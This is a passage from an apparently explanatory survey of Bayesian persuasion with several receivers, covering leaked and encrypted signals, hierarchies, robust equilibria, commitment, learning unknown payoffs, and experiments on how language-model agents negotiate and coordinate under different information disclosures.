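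Their remedy is to advise some receivers against adopting even in the good state, so that an overheard "refuse" no longer proves that the state is bad. Suppose a seller needs just one sale and has three identical buyers, who each gain ⅓ from a good product and lose 1 from a bad one. Good and bad products are equally common. With secure channels she can recommend every bad product to exactly one buyer and always make a sale. If each buyer might see one other buyer's message, the best recommendations for 9 good and 9 bad products are these:

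| Who hears "buy" | Good products | Bad products |
|---|---|---|
| First and second buyers | 3 | 0 |
| First and third buyers | 3 | 0 |
| Second and third buyers | 3 | 0 |
| One buyer alone | 0 | 3, one for each buyer |
| All three buyers | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 5 |

When the first buyer hears "buy" and sees that the second has heard it too, the product is one of 4, of which 3 are good. The odds are the same if the second has heard "refuse". The first buyer breaks even in both cases, so he buys. The seller sells 4 of the 9 bad products, compared with 9 if no messages leak and 3 if all of them do.

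Larger groups can reduce the sender's payoff much more. With submodular payoffs, the private optimum can exceed the best leak-proof payoff by a factor proportional to *k*. With supermodular payoffs, the factor can roughly double with each extra leak, until it is comparable to the number of receivers.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove the second result with a line of receivers whose persuasion levels are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The first receiver's adoption is worth 2 to the sender, the second's 4, the third's 8 and so on, but a receiver counts only if everyone before him adopts. The state is almost always bad. With 16 receivers, the sender earns about 18 on average from private signals and about 4 from public ones. If each receiver might see any four messages, she can't guarantee more than about 4.

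Four messages are enough because they allow a binary search. If the first receiver has heard "adopt", someone who checks the middle of the line, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, needs only four checks to find a receiver who has heard "adopt" and whose successor has not. The best private policy always recommends adoption to an unbroken run of receivers from the start of the line, so these messages reveal exactly where the run ends, just as a public signal would.

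### Leaks at random

The worst leaks may be unlikely, so in the second model leaks occur at random. Receivers respond as best suits them, and the sender maximises her average payoff. The table shows how many times larger the private optimum can be than her best payoff with leaks, ignoring constant factors.

| What leaks | Supermodular payoff | Submodular payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The *k* most damaging messages for each receiver | 2ᵏ, up to the number of receivers | *k* |
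| One random receiver sees *k* random messages | constant | constant |
| *k* random receivers share their messages with one another | about *k* | constant, unless nearly everyone shares |
| *k* random messages become public | *k* | at most *k* |
| Each receiver sees a separate random set of *k* messages | at most 2ᵏ, up to the number of receivers | at most *k* |

For supermodular payoffs, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that policies that always recommend adoption to the easiest receivers first cannot avoid the losses in the third and fourth rows. The proof does not cover other policies, which might do better.

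The sender can limit losses from leaks by masking, or removing the information from messages that are likely to leak. Suppose 10 of 100 receivers, chosen at random, will post their messages online. The sender ranks the receivers from easiest to hardest to persuade and picks a block of ten consecutive receivers. She tells everyone after the block to refuse in both states. When she recommends adoption in the bad state, she works down the ranking from the easiest receiver and always stops somewhere inside the block.

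About one time in three, nobody in the block posts a message. The other adopters then learn nothing from the posts, because receivers before the block hear "adopt" whenever anyone does, and receivers after the block never hear it. The sender loses the payoff from recommendations that would have stopped outside the block, but she can choose the most valuable of the ten blocks.

The revelation principle also fails when signals leak. A sender who knows that one receiver will see another's message can encode her advice in how the two messages relate, such as "adopt if they match". Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with three receivers in which three possible messages work strictly better than two, even though each receiver has only two actions.

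### When the sender knows who is listening

More leaks can even help the sender. Suppose the seller has her three original buyers, Ann, Ben and Cal, and wants as many sales as possible. Without leaks, she makes 450 sales from 100 good and 100 bad products. If Ann sees Cal's messages, she can make at most 410.

Now suppose Cal can also see Ben's messages. For each product, the seller tosses a fair coin and includes the result in Ben's message. If it lands heads, she sends Cal the opposite of her real advice. Cal sees the result and can decode his message. Ann sees only Cal's coded message, which is equally likely to read "buy" or "refuse" whatever the real advice is. Cal also learns what Ben has heard, but Ben hears "buy" whenever Cal does, so this does no harm and sales return to 450.

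Babichenko and colleagues turn this idea into a general theorem. In their model, the sender has several channels and each receiver sees some of them. One receiver dominates another if he sees every channel the other sees. One arrangement of channels is at least as good for the sender as a second, in every persuasion problem, exactly when every receiver who dominates another in the first arrangement also dominates him in the second. If no receiver dominates another, the sender can achieve anything she could with fully private channels.

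The sender can send a secret to one receiver on a shared channel by scrambling it with a separate random key for each of the channel's other listeners. She sends each key on a channel that the intended receiver sees but the corresponding listener does not. Such a channel exists unless the listener dominates the intended receiver, meaning that the listener sees every channel the receiver sees. The method works even if receivers affect one another's payoffs. Galperti and Perego had earlier reached a similar result for people who pass information through a network.

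Many common patterns of overhearing are therefore harmless. If four or more people stand in a ring and each sees only his own message and those of his two neighbours, nobody dominates anyone. The sender also needs few channels. Four are enough for six receivers if each sees a different pair, and ten are enough for 252 if each sees a different set of five.

However, the sender must know who sees which messages. The coin toss gives no protection if Ann might also see Ben's messages. A sender who can't predict the leaks has to fall back on policies like those of Haghtalab and colleagues.

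### Managers who see what their staff are told

Encryption can't keep one receiver's signal private from another who sees everything the first sees, such as a manager who can read all the messages her staff receive. Zabarnyi studies organisations in which each person has at most one direct superior, who sees everything that person sees. These reporting lines form a set of separate trees, which mathematicians call a forest.

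In his example, a supplier needs at least two of three people, a manager and her two subordinates, to buy a product. The product is equally likely to be good or bad. Everyone gains 1 from a good product, while the manager loses 1 from a bad one and each subordinate loses 2. The manager is therefore willing to buy without any information, and each subordinate has a persuasion level of ½.

If the manager can't see the subordinates' messages, the supplier always succeeds. It recommends good products to both subordinates and each bad product to just one of them, and the manager buys everything. But if she can see the messages, she knows that a product recommended to only one subordinate is bad. She refuses it, and the supplier succeeds only half the time.

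The supplier can recover most of this loss by also recommending some good products to only one subordinate. The table shows the best policy for three good and three bad products.

| Who buys | Good products | Bad products |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and first subordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Manager and second subordinate | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 1 |

When the manager sees a recommendation to only one subordinate, the product is equally likely to be good or bad, so she is just willing to buy. Each subordinate is told to buy two good products for every bad one, and is also just willing to buy. The supplier succeeds with five products out of six. If one subordinate could also see the other's messages, the three would form a chain of command, and the highest possible success rate would be ¾, which a public signal would also achieve.

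Chains of this kind can make good policies hard to compute. For supermodular payoffs, which are easy to handle with private signals, Zabarnyi proves that the problem is NP-hard even when the receivers form separate chains of only three people. Unless P = NP, no approximation method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in time polynomial in both the problem's size and the required accuracy.

His proof starts from the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. He replaces each member of the network with a chain of three receivers. For some bad products, the sender does best by sending every chain one of two patterns of messages, and she gains when linked chains get different patterns. Finding her best payoff therefore also gives the largest possible number of links between the two groups.

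For supermodular payoffs, Zabarnyi gives an efficient method that guarantees the sender at least 1/k of the private optimum in an organisation with k levels. With three levels, the sender follows the best private policy a third of the time in the bad state and otherwise tells everyone to refuse. In the good state, she sometimes sends the same mixed messages as in the bad state, so that managers can't tell the two states apart. If her payoff depends only on the number of adopters, she can compute the best policy exactly. That result fails when people can have two superiors who do not see each other's messages.

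### When receivers settle on another equilibrium

Even when every message stays private, receivers who affect one another may not do what the sender intends. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) gives an example with two firms. Good and bad projects are equally likely, and a firm that stays out gets 0.

| Payoff from investing | Good project, alone | Good project, together | Bad project, alone | Bad project, together |
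|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 2 | 5 | −7 | −4 |
| Second firm | 1 | 4 | −8 | −5 |

The sender wants as many investors as possible. If she can choose the equilibrium, she should always tell the first firm to invest, and tell the second to invest in every good project and 80 percent of bad ones. On average, 1.9 firms then invest. But the first firm learns nothing from advice that never changes. If it expects the second to stay out, it would lose 2.5 on average by investing, so it stays out too. The second firm will not invest alone either, so the same messages also allow an equilibrium in which nobody invests.

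The revelation principle can't rule out this outcome. Merging signals into recommendations preserves the equilibrium the sender wants but can also create new ones. A more detailed signal might have prevented the bad equilibrium by giving one firm information about what the other knew. Bergemann and Morris point out that the revelation principle in mechanism design fails in the same way when the designer can't choose the equilibrium.

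To be sure of investment, the sender must first convince one firm to invest regardless of what the other does. She can then convince the other firm that the first is probably convinced, and so on. So she must plan the firms' beliefs about each other's beliefs as well as their beliefs about the project.

In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020) work directly with agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs. They describe which combinations of beliefs a sender can create and how to choose among them, whether she expects agents to play the best equilibrium for her or the worst. In their extension of concavification, the sender first finds the best private information to add at each possible shared belief, then uses a public signal to move the shared belief. They solve a two-firm investment game for a sender who expects the worst equilibrium.

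### Being willing to go first

Morris and colleagues found a simpler test for games in which each player has two actions and is more willing to act when others do. They suppose that the sender approaches the players one at a time, in an order that may be random and may depend on the state. Each player knows how she chooses the order but not his own place in it. Their condition, sequential obedience, requires each player to strictly prefer acting when she approaches him, even if he expects only the players before him to act.

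The order is imaginary, and the players still act simultaneously. For six good and six bad projects, the sender in their example can use these orders:

| Imaginary order | Good projects | Bad projects |
|---|---|---|
| First firm, then second | 4 | 2 |
| Second firm, then first | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody invests | 0 | 3 |

When the first firm comes first, it expects to invest alone and earns 4 × 2 − 2 × 7 = −6. When it comes second, it expects the other firm to invest too and earns 2 × 5 − 1 × 4 = 6. These sum to zero, so it just breaks even, as does the second firm. If the sender recommends slightly fewer bad projects, both firms strictly prefer to invest. She can therefore get as close as she likes to an average of 1.5 investors, even in the worst equilibrium.

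To carry out this plan, the sender gives each firm a number. She draws a number from a very wide range, gives it to the firm that comes first and gives the next number to the other. For a few good projects, she instead gives both firms the number 1. A firm that receives the number 1 is almost certain that the project is good, so it invests whatever the other firm does.

A firm with the number 2 knows that the other firm has 1 or 3, and that a firm with 1 invests. Even if it expects a firm with 3 to stay out, it faces the choice that sequential obedience describes, so it invests. A firm with 3 can then rely on a firm with 2 to invest, and the same argument applies to each higher number. This works only if the numbers stay private. If firms with 5 and 6 compared numbers, both would know that the project was good with probability ⅔, and both staying out would again be an equilibrium.

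This table gives the average number of investors under the best policies for the two firms.

| Type of signal | If firms play the best equilibrium | If firms play the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| Private | 1.90 | 1.50 |

Morris and colleagues prove that an outcome can occur in the worst equilibrium only if it satisfies both ordinary and sequential obedience. These conditions are also sufficient if there is a state in which each player would act whatever the others did, and everyone sometimes acts in that state. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) gives a three-agent example, with no uncertainty about the state, where ordinary obedience holds but sequential obedience fails.

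The sender's problem is still a linear programme, but it now includes every order of players as well as every set. Ten players form 1,024 sets, whose members can be ordered in almost ten million ways in total.

Some games allow a shortcut. In the two-firm example, suppose the firms switch to investing one after the other, and add up what each gains by switching. The total is 6 for a good project and −12 for a bad one, whichever firm goes first. Each good project can therefore offset half a bad one, which gives the 1.5. Games in which such totals never depend on the order are called potential games. Morris and colleagues show that in these games the sender should get either everyone or nobody to act, as long as the players are not too different and she does not prefer partial participation.

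A sender who can use only public signals can also plan for agents to coordinate in the way that is worst for the sender. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study this problem when investors have private information. They find that the best public policy removes each investor's uncertainty about what the others will do.

The gap between the best and worst equilibria can disappear if agents revise their actions over time and the sender can respond. In *Informational Puts* (2024), the sender says nothing while agents choose the action she wants. If they begin to abandon it, she releases information that will probably restore their confidence and won't make them too pessimistic if the news is bad. Agents who expect this response have no reason to abandon the action. The paper also shows that the sender would not want to change this plan later,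 so she doesn't have to commit to it in advance, but agents must still be able to trust that each signal follows the stated rule.

### When nobody can check the policy

Commitment provides that trust. Without commitment, the government in the original investment example would recommend all 200 projects and the firm would ignore the recommendations, so investments would fall from 155 to 0.

Counting the recommendations can restore all 155 investments. Suppose the government must submit all 200 verdicts together, and the firm rejects them all unless exactly 155 are favourable. The government could secretly replace a good project on its list with a bad one, but it wouldn't gain from this because it values every investment equally. Xiao Lin and Ce Liu call a policy credible if the sender can't gain by rearranging her messages while keeping the frequency of each message the same. Every policy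 is credible in this sense if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state.

A sender who cannot commit may be unable to persuade. For example, a used-car dealer who keeps the cars she does not sell would rather sell the bad ones. She will put whatever "good" labels she is allowed on bad cars first, so buyers learn nothing useful from the labels.

When receivers affect one another, counting the messages each one gets may not reveal whether the sender has deviated, because the sender can change how the messages are correlated without changing those counts. Suppose each firm in Bergemann and Morris's two-firm game loses an extra 0.05 if both invest, and the government gets 1 for each investment plus a bonus of 0.05 for each project in which both firms invest. If the government can commit, it should recommend each bad project to just one firm. Each firm is then told to invest in about 50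 of 100 bad projects, loses 50 on them and gains 50 on the good ones.

But the government could secretly recommend the same 50 bad projects to both firms and collect the bonus. Each firm would receive as many recommendations as before but would lose 52.5 on the bad projects. Firms that expected this would follow the government's advice on at most about 47.6 percent of bad projects, as with public signals. The firms could catch the government by comparing records afterwards. This problem does not arise in Arieli and Babichenko's model, because no receiver cares what the others do.

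Repeated dealings also help, but they may achieve only part of what commitment would. Suppose projects arrive one at a time, each for a new firm, and everyone later learns whether each project was good. If firms ignore the government forever once it recommends a bad project, a patient government will recommend only good ones and get investment half the time.

The sender can't reach 77.5 percent this way. To do so, it would have to recommend some bad projects but not others. It will pass over a bad project only if recommending it would lose at least as much future investment as it would gain now. But then the bad projects it does recommend also lose as much investment as they gain, so on average the sender does no better than if it recommended none.

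The government could do better if firms could check its lottery. Suppose an outside auditor randomly draws the bad projects that the government may recommend, and publishes the result after each firm has decided. Firms can then punish the government only when it recommends a bad project that was not drawn. A patient government would follow the draw, and firms would again invest 77.5 percent of the time.

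## Can a sender steer agents whose payoffs she does not know?

Every policy so far relies on payoffs that the sender may not know. In the original investment example, the government recommends 55 percent of bad projects because it knows that a good project earns the firm 0.55. If the true figure were 0.54, the firm would reject every recommendation.

But the government can learn what the firm wants from its choices. Suppose there are 1,000 projects, one after another, and the government knows only that *x*, the firm's gain from a good project, is between 0 and 1. It starts by recommending every good project and half of the bad ones. If the firm follows a recommendation to invest, *x* is at least 0.5, and if it refuses, *x* is lower. The government then tests the middle of the remaining range in the same way. Ten tests narrow the range to a width of about 0.001. For the rest of the projects,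 the government should recommend a share of the bad ones equal to the bottom of that range, because the firm would refuse to invest if the share were even slightly above *x*, while a share slightly below *x* loses the government very few investments.

Regret measures the sender's loss from this learning as the difference between what she earns and what she would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Here, that policy leads to 775 investments on average. Each test needs a recommendation to invest, which comes up at least half the time, so ten tests take at most 20 projects on average and lose at most 15.5 investments. The slightly cautious policy used afterwards loses at most another half an investment, so the regret is at most 16. A method is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

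These tests work only if the firm considers one project at a time. A firm that knew about them could refuse good advice early on to get more honest advice later.

### Receivers who change from round to round

Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion*, were the first to study regret with several receivers. In each round, every receiver has one of a few types, which determines his payoffs. The sender chooses her policy without knowing the types and learns them only after the round. The sequence of types can be arbitrary, even one that an adversary fixed in advance. As in Arieli and Babichenko's model, signals are private, each receiver has two actions, and no receiver's action affects another's payoff.

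If the sender's payoff is submodular, an efficient method earns her about 63 percent of what the best fixed policy would have earned, minus a loss that grows with the square root of the number of rounds and with the number of different combinations of receivers' types that occur. With a million rounds, ten combinations and payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.006 per round. But twenty receivers with two types each have over a million possible combinations. If all of them occur, the method guarantees her nothing until about 690 billion rounds have passed.

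For supermodular and anonymous payoffs, Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction, even one percent, under a standard assumption in computer science. These cases were easy when the sender knew the receivers' payoffs, but they become hard because she must choose each message before knowing which type will read it. In the proof, she needs two adopters, and in the state that matters most, a message can persuade only one of a receiver's types. She must therefore choose one type of each receiver to target, so that types that occur together are targeted together. Even rough solutions to this labelling puzzle are NP-hard to find. A sender who can first ask receivers for their types, using the menus described earlier, avoids this problem.

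### A receiver with an unknown source

The sender may know what a receiver wants but not what other information he has. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) give the example of a marketing platform whose customers also consult a review site. The platform knows each product's quality and sees who buys, but it never sees the reviews.

Suppose the firm in the investment example runs a test that is right 80 percent of the time, and the government knows nothing about the test's accuracy. The government can vary the belief that its message would create and record how often the firm invests in each state.

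| Belief in the good state from the government's message alone | Share of good projects the firm invests in | Share of bad projects the firm invests in |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.31 to 0.88 | 80% | 20% |
| Above 0.88 | 100% | 100% |

The first jump occurs at the belief where a favourable test result is just enough to persuade the firm. Its size in each state is how often the firm gets that result. The second jump gives the same information about unfavourable results. The "weak" and "strong" ratings in the government's best policy for a test it can't see create these same two beliefs, so the government now knows enough to use that policy.

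With more states, the outside signals can divide the possible beliefs into exponentially many regions. Vurankaya and Topcu avoid exploring them all by searching along a single line, on which each outside signal causes at most one jump. The sender then commits to a slightly cautious policy for the remaining rounds. Her regret grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power ¾. Ignoring constants, regret equals 10 percent of the number of rounds after 10,000 rounds and 1 percent after 100 million. The number of exploratory rounds is polynomial, but computing the final policy can take exponential time.

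The method requires an outside source that never changes and whose signals are independent of the sender's, conditional on the state. The sender must also know a minimum size for the regions so that she doesn't miss any. Seeing the state as well as the receiver's action helps her. In a related problem where the learner sees only actions, no-regret learning is generally impossible.

### Agents in an unknown game

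When agents affect one another, the sender also has to learn how each agent's payoff depends on what the others do. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who knows the agents' available actions but not their payoffs. In each round, she announces a rule for drawing recommendations, sends each agent his own privately and sees what everyone does. There is no hidden state, so the obedient rules are Aumann's correlated equilibria.

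What the sender can infer about the agents' payoffs depends on how they choose. Some agents always take the best action given what their recommendation reveals. Others choose noisily among the actions that are at least as good as the recommended one, and are more likely to take better ones.

The next table gives an example similar to theirs. It shows one agent's payoffs in two possible games, depending on whether the other agent goes left or right.

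| Action | First game: left, right | Second game: left, right | First game, average if left has probability ⅜ | Second game, average if left has probability ⅜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 8 | 0, 8 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| C | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| D | 7, 1 | 5, 3 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

In both games, an agent who always chooses the best action switches from A to B when the probability of left reaches ¼, to C when it reaches ½ and to D when it reaches ¾. No recommendation can make him behave differently in the two games, so the sender can't tell which one he is playing. She can tell if the agent is noisy. If he is told to play A when left has probability ⅜, he will sometimes play C in the second game but never in the first, because C is better than A only in the second.

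Alanqary and colleagues prove that noisy choices reveal each agent's payoffs, except for their scale and any part that his own action can't affect. The result holds outside knife-edge cases and requires that no action is always at least as good as another. If agents instead always choose their best action, their choices reveal only which beliefs make each action best, and those beliefs can be the same in many different games.

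Learning therefore gets harder as agents become more rational, because they make informative mistakes less often. If an agent with four actions chooses at random among those at least as good as the recommended one, about 18 observations are enough for the sender to be 99 percent sure whether he would ever make a particular switch. If he is up to 150 times as likely to choose the best action as one only as good as the recommended one, she needs about 2,700 observations to guarantee the same certainty.

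The sender can still learn to give advice that exact choosers will follow. She guesses their payoffs and recommends a correlated equilibrium for that guess. She keeps recommending it until an agent disobeys, which rules out that guess and many others like it. Alanqary and colleagues prove that, for both kinds of agent, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound is also proportional to the number of combinations of actions, which is over a million for twenty agents with two actions each.

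However, their regret measures how much agents could gain by disobeying, not what the sender loses. In the fishing example, the harbour master could always tell the first boat to fish heavily and the second to fish lightly. Both skippers would obey, so his regret would be zero, but the boats would average 4.5, compared with 5.25 under his best rule.

### Adding payments

A sender who can pay agents can learn more about their payoffs. In the two games above, suppose she pays the other agent enough to make him always go left, then offers the first agent a bonus for playing A. He plays A only if the bonus is at least 7 in the first game, or at least 5 in the second, so even an exact chooser reveals which game he is playing. She can also use the bonus to learn the scale of his payoffs, which she cannot learn from recommendations alone.

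Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, use payments in this way with agents who learn as they play. They assume only that each agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that over time he does about as well as he would have with the best fixed strategy. A learner who is almost indifferent between two actions may play either, so his choices reveal little. The sender therefore tests two bonuses for an action, in separate blocks of rounds, and makes them different enough in size that at least one is well away from the amount that would make him indifferent. If the agent takes the action in at least three-quarters of a block, the bonus was at least roughly that amount, and if he takes it in at most a quarter, the bonus was at most roughly that amount. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

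The sender makes no recommendations during these tests. Once she has estimates, she uses recommendations to choose the outcome and payments to make agents trust them. Each agent gets a small bonus if everyone obeys, and those who obey get a large payment if anyone disobeys. An agent therefore gains by obeying even if he expects others not to, which prevents the agents from settling into a bad equilibrium, as the two firms in the previous section could. When everyone obeys, the sender pays only the small bonuses. She can make them smaller the longer the interaction will last, because the outcome she recommends is close to an equilibrium without payments.

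This also works in games with several moves, where the sender reveals each recommendation only when it is needed. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that the sender's average payoff approaches what she would get in her best equilibrium, and that average payments shrink to zero, though total payments still grow with the number of rounds. Average payments shrink more slowly than the shortfall in her payoff. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, then over 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is about 0.01 per round and the payment to each agent is about 0.1 per round.

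Experiments tested the method on two small games. In a stag hunt, both players get 1 if they both hunt stag, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts hare gets 0.7 if the other hunts stag and 0.6 if both hunt hare. In 20 simulations, the players began obeying almost at once, and the sender took longer to settle on recommending stag to both. This was an easy test, since hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. In a simplified poker game, disobedience, payments and the sender's shortfall all fell over 50,000 rounds.

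The proofs assume that agents keep a separate memory for each label the sender attaches to a round, so habits from the tests don't carry over into later play. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as an open problem.

### Training a sender and a receiver together

An earlier approach trained both sides by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop the commitment assumption and let the sender and receiver adapt to each other. The receiver may learn to ignore the sender's messages because they are almost random at first. The sender then has no reason to make them informative, and neither side can fix this alone.

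Lin and colleagues argue that action recommendations make this more likely, because a receiver with only one message per action tends either to obey completely or to ignore everything. Lin and colleagues allow more varied messages, such as a map, and adapt the obedience condition accordingly. Given what a message reveals, the receiver's usual response to it must serve the receiver at least as well as its usual response to any other message. During training, the sender incurs a penalty whenever this condition fails. The sender's updates also include a term, which Lin and colleagues call the signalling gradient, that accounts for how changing its message would affect the receiver's action.

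In the first test, a professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and the professor gains 1 for every hire. The table gives the theoretical payoffs per student for the outcome each method reached.

| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obedience penalty | Employer ignores the letters | 0 | 0 |
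| DIAL, an older method that trains the sender to help the receiver | Honest letters | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Obedience penalty | Letters recommend all strong students and half the weak ones | ⅔ | 0 |

The last row shows the best policy for a professor who could commit. The signalling gradient made little difference here, since each letter is independent of the others. The gradient was essential in the second test, where the receiver moves around a grid of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 squares, looking for a green apple it can't see. The sender can see the green apple and a red one, but gains only if the receiver reaches the red one.

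These results depend on unusual access to the receiver, because the sender's training updates use the receiver's decision rule directly, along with estimates of the receiver's rewards. A patient receiver could also resist. The employer might refuse to hire anyone until the letters became more honest, even if following them was already worthwhile. As a partial remedy, Lin and colleagues require messages to benefit the receiver by some margin, and larger margins led to more honest letters.

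### Advice over several steps

*Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026) studies agents who make decisions in sequence. It requires that obeying the recommendations be optimal at every step and after every possible history, not just on average. This includes histories that never occur if everyone obeys. In the model, everyone knows the payoffs and the current state, so recommendations serve only to coordinate.

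Suppose the two boats fish for two seasons. The harbour master tells both to fish lightly in the first, and threatens to tell both to fish heavily in the second if either disobeys. If both obey, he uses his best rule in the second season, which earns each boat 5.25 on average. A skipper who disobeyed would gain 1 in the first season but earn at most 2 in the second, so obeying the whole plan is best on average. But if the harbour master had to carry out the threat, each skipper would earn nothing by obeying and 2 by fishing lightly, so the plan fails Sun and Nayyar's condition.

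They find suitable advice by working backwards. For each state that could arise in the last period, they solve a linear programme for the sender's best recommendations that agents would be willing to follow. The resulting payoffs are the values of reaching each state, which they use to solve the period before.

Sun and Nayyar also argue that the sender loses nothing by basing her advice only on the current state and ignoring the past. The two boats are a counterexample. If nothing about the bay changes between seasons, the skippers must be willing to follow such advice in each season separately, and each boat earns at most 5.25 + 5.25 = 10.5 on average. The harbour master can do better with a different threat. If a skipper disobeys in the first season, she tells him to fish lightly in the second and the other skipper to fish heavily. Both would obey those instructions, and the offender would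 earn 2 instead of 5.25, a loss of 3.25 that outweighs the 1 he gained by disobeying. Both boats therefore fish lightly in the first season, and each earns 6 + 5.25 = 11.25.

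## How do language-model agents respond to the information they are given?

Researchers can infer agents' preferences from their choices only if the agents choose in some regular way, such as always taking the best action. A language model receives information as text and responds in text, and no theorem predicts how it will respond, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

Two experiments from November 2026 changed what language-model agents could see without changing the rules of each game. Both compare a few fixed ways of disclosing information, and neither computes or tests an optimal private policy.

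### Knowing what the other side wants

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three kinds of market. In the main tests, copies of one model played all the roles, each told to maximise its own gains. With "least" information, an agent knew only its own values or costs. "Coarse" information added rough facts about the others, such as which good a trading partner preferred, and "full" information added the others' exact values. The researchers disclosed only true information.

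In the trading game, two agents swap goods over at most eight messages. Suppose A has three apples and one pear, and B has one apple and three pears. A values an apple at 45 and a pear at 55, while B values an apple at 95 and a pear at 5. Their combined gain is largest if A swaps three apples for three pears, which gains A 30 and B 270. But A could offer only one apple for the three pears. Both would still benefit, A by 120 and B by 80, but the total gain would fall from 300 to 200.

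This offer is safer if A knows B's exact values, because A can then see that B still gains. If A knows only that B prefers apples, B might value an apple at 55 and a pear at 45, and would then lose 80 by accepting.

The table gives some of the results as percentages of the maximum total gain. The trading figures cover 90 markets and the auction figures 30.

| Setting | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
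|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

In trade, the two models in the table that lost from full information were already close to the maximum total gain, so the agents could increase it only slightly and competed mostly over how to divide it. In markets where the second agent had more to gain from offers like A's, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 had been missing good trades, and exact values helped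 it propose better ones, which raised both agents' gains.

### Finding gains and capturing them

Erdogan and colleagues score both the best offer anyone makes and the final outcome. The best-offer score measures how well agents find gains. The difference between the two scores measures the gains they found but did not realise, often because each side was trying to capture a larger share.

The auctions show the difference most clearly. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is too low. A buyer who would pay 80 and a seller whose cost is 40 can share a gain of 40 by trading. If the buyer bids 50 and the seller asks 70,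 they don't trade and gain nothing.

With full information, sellers set asking prices further above their costs in all ten models, buyers bid further below their values in nine, and total gains fell in nine. With either kind of information, Claude Opus 5.5's prices paired buyers and sellers who could have produced more than 99 percent of the maximum gains, so nearly all of its loss came from bids that were below the paired seller's asking price. Reaching 99 percent is not hard here, however, because it only requires buyers with higher values to bid more than other buyers and sellers with lower costs to ask for less than other sellers.

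In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiate a single price, and any price they agree on gives the same total gain. An equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. With four messages allowed, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 percent but made the agreements less equal. Their average score fell from 0.84, equivalent to a 70–30 split, to 0.24, equivalent to a 94–6 split.

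The order of moves also mattered. When a negotiation allows only two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses, so a proposer who knows the other's limit can demand almost all the gains. GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took 69 percent of the gains with coarse information and 97 percent with full information. Longer negotiations made the split more even for most models, but not for Grok 4.7.

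Full information becomes more useful when good trades are harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, it improved every model's proposals and raised total gains for nine of them. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with full information when there were two goods, rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the maximum.

Exact values can also help when a mediator receives them instead of the negotiators. In a separate test on four models, the researchers instructed a third copy of the model to maximise total gains by proposing one trade, which each agent could accept or reject. With full information, this mediator came close to the maximum. On the same markets, agents who negotiated directly did better with coarse information than with full information. The mediator also had a different goal and prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who holds the information.

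Some of the results also hold in markets with different models on each side. Full information lowered auction gains by 5 to 15 percentage points in all six pairings of four models. But all the main tests used low reasoning effort, and the error estimates include variation between markets but not variation in a model's answers across repeated runs of the same market.

### Watching what others do

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) studied what happens when agents can see one another's past actions. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, played six games of 20 rounds each. The agents could not talk. By default, each saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result. A manager could add links, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. With ten agents, there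 are 90 possible links.

The experiment had 1,080 episodes, with 12 repetitions of each condition. The next table shows the group's total payoff with no links and with all 90 links. Later rounds count slightly less toward the total. Higher scores are better, and they are comparable only within a game.

| Game | No links | All links |
|---|---|---|
| Try an unknown option that turns out to be better | 1,823 | 2,031 |
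| Choose numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Hunt a stag, which succeeds only if all ten take part | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Contribute to a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
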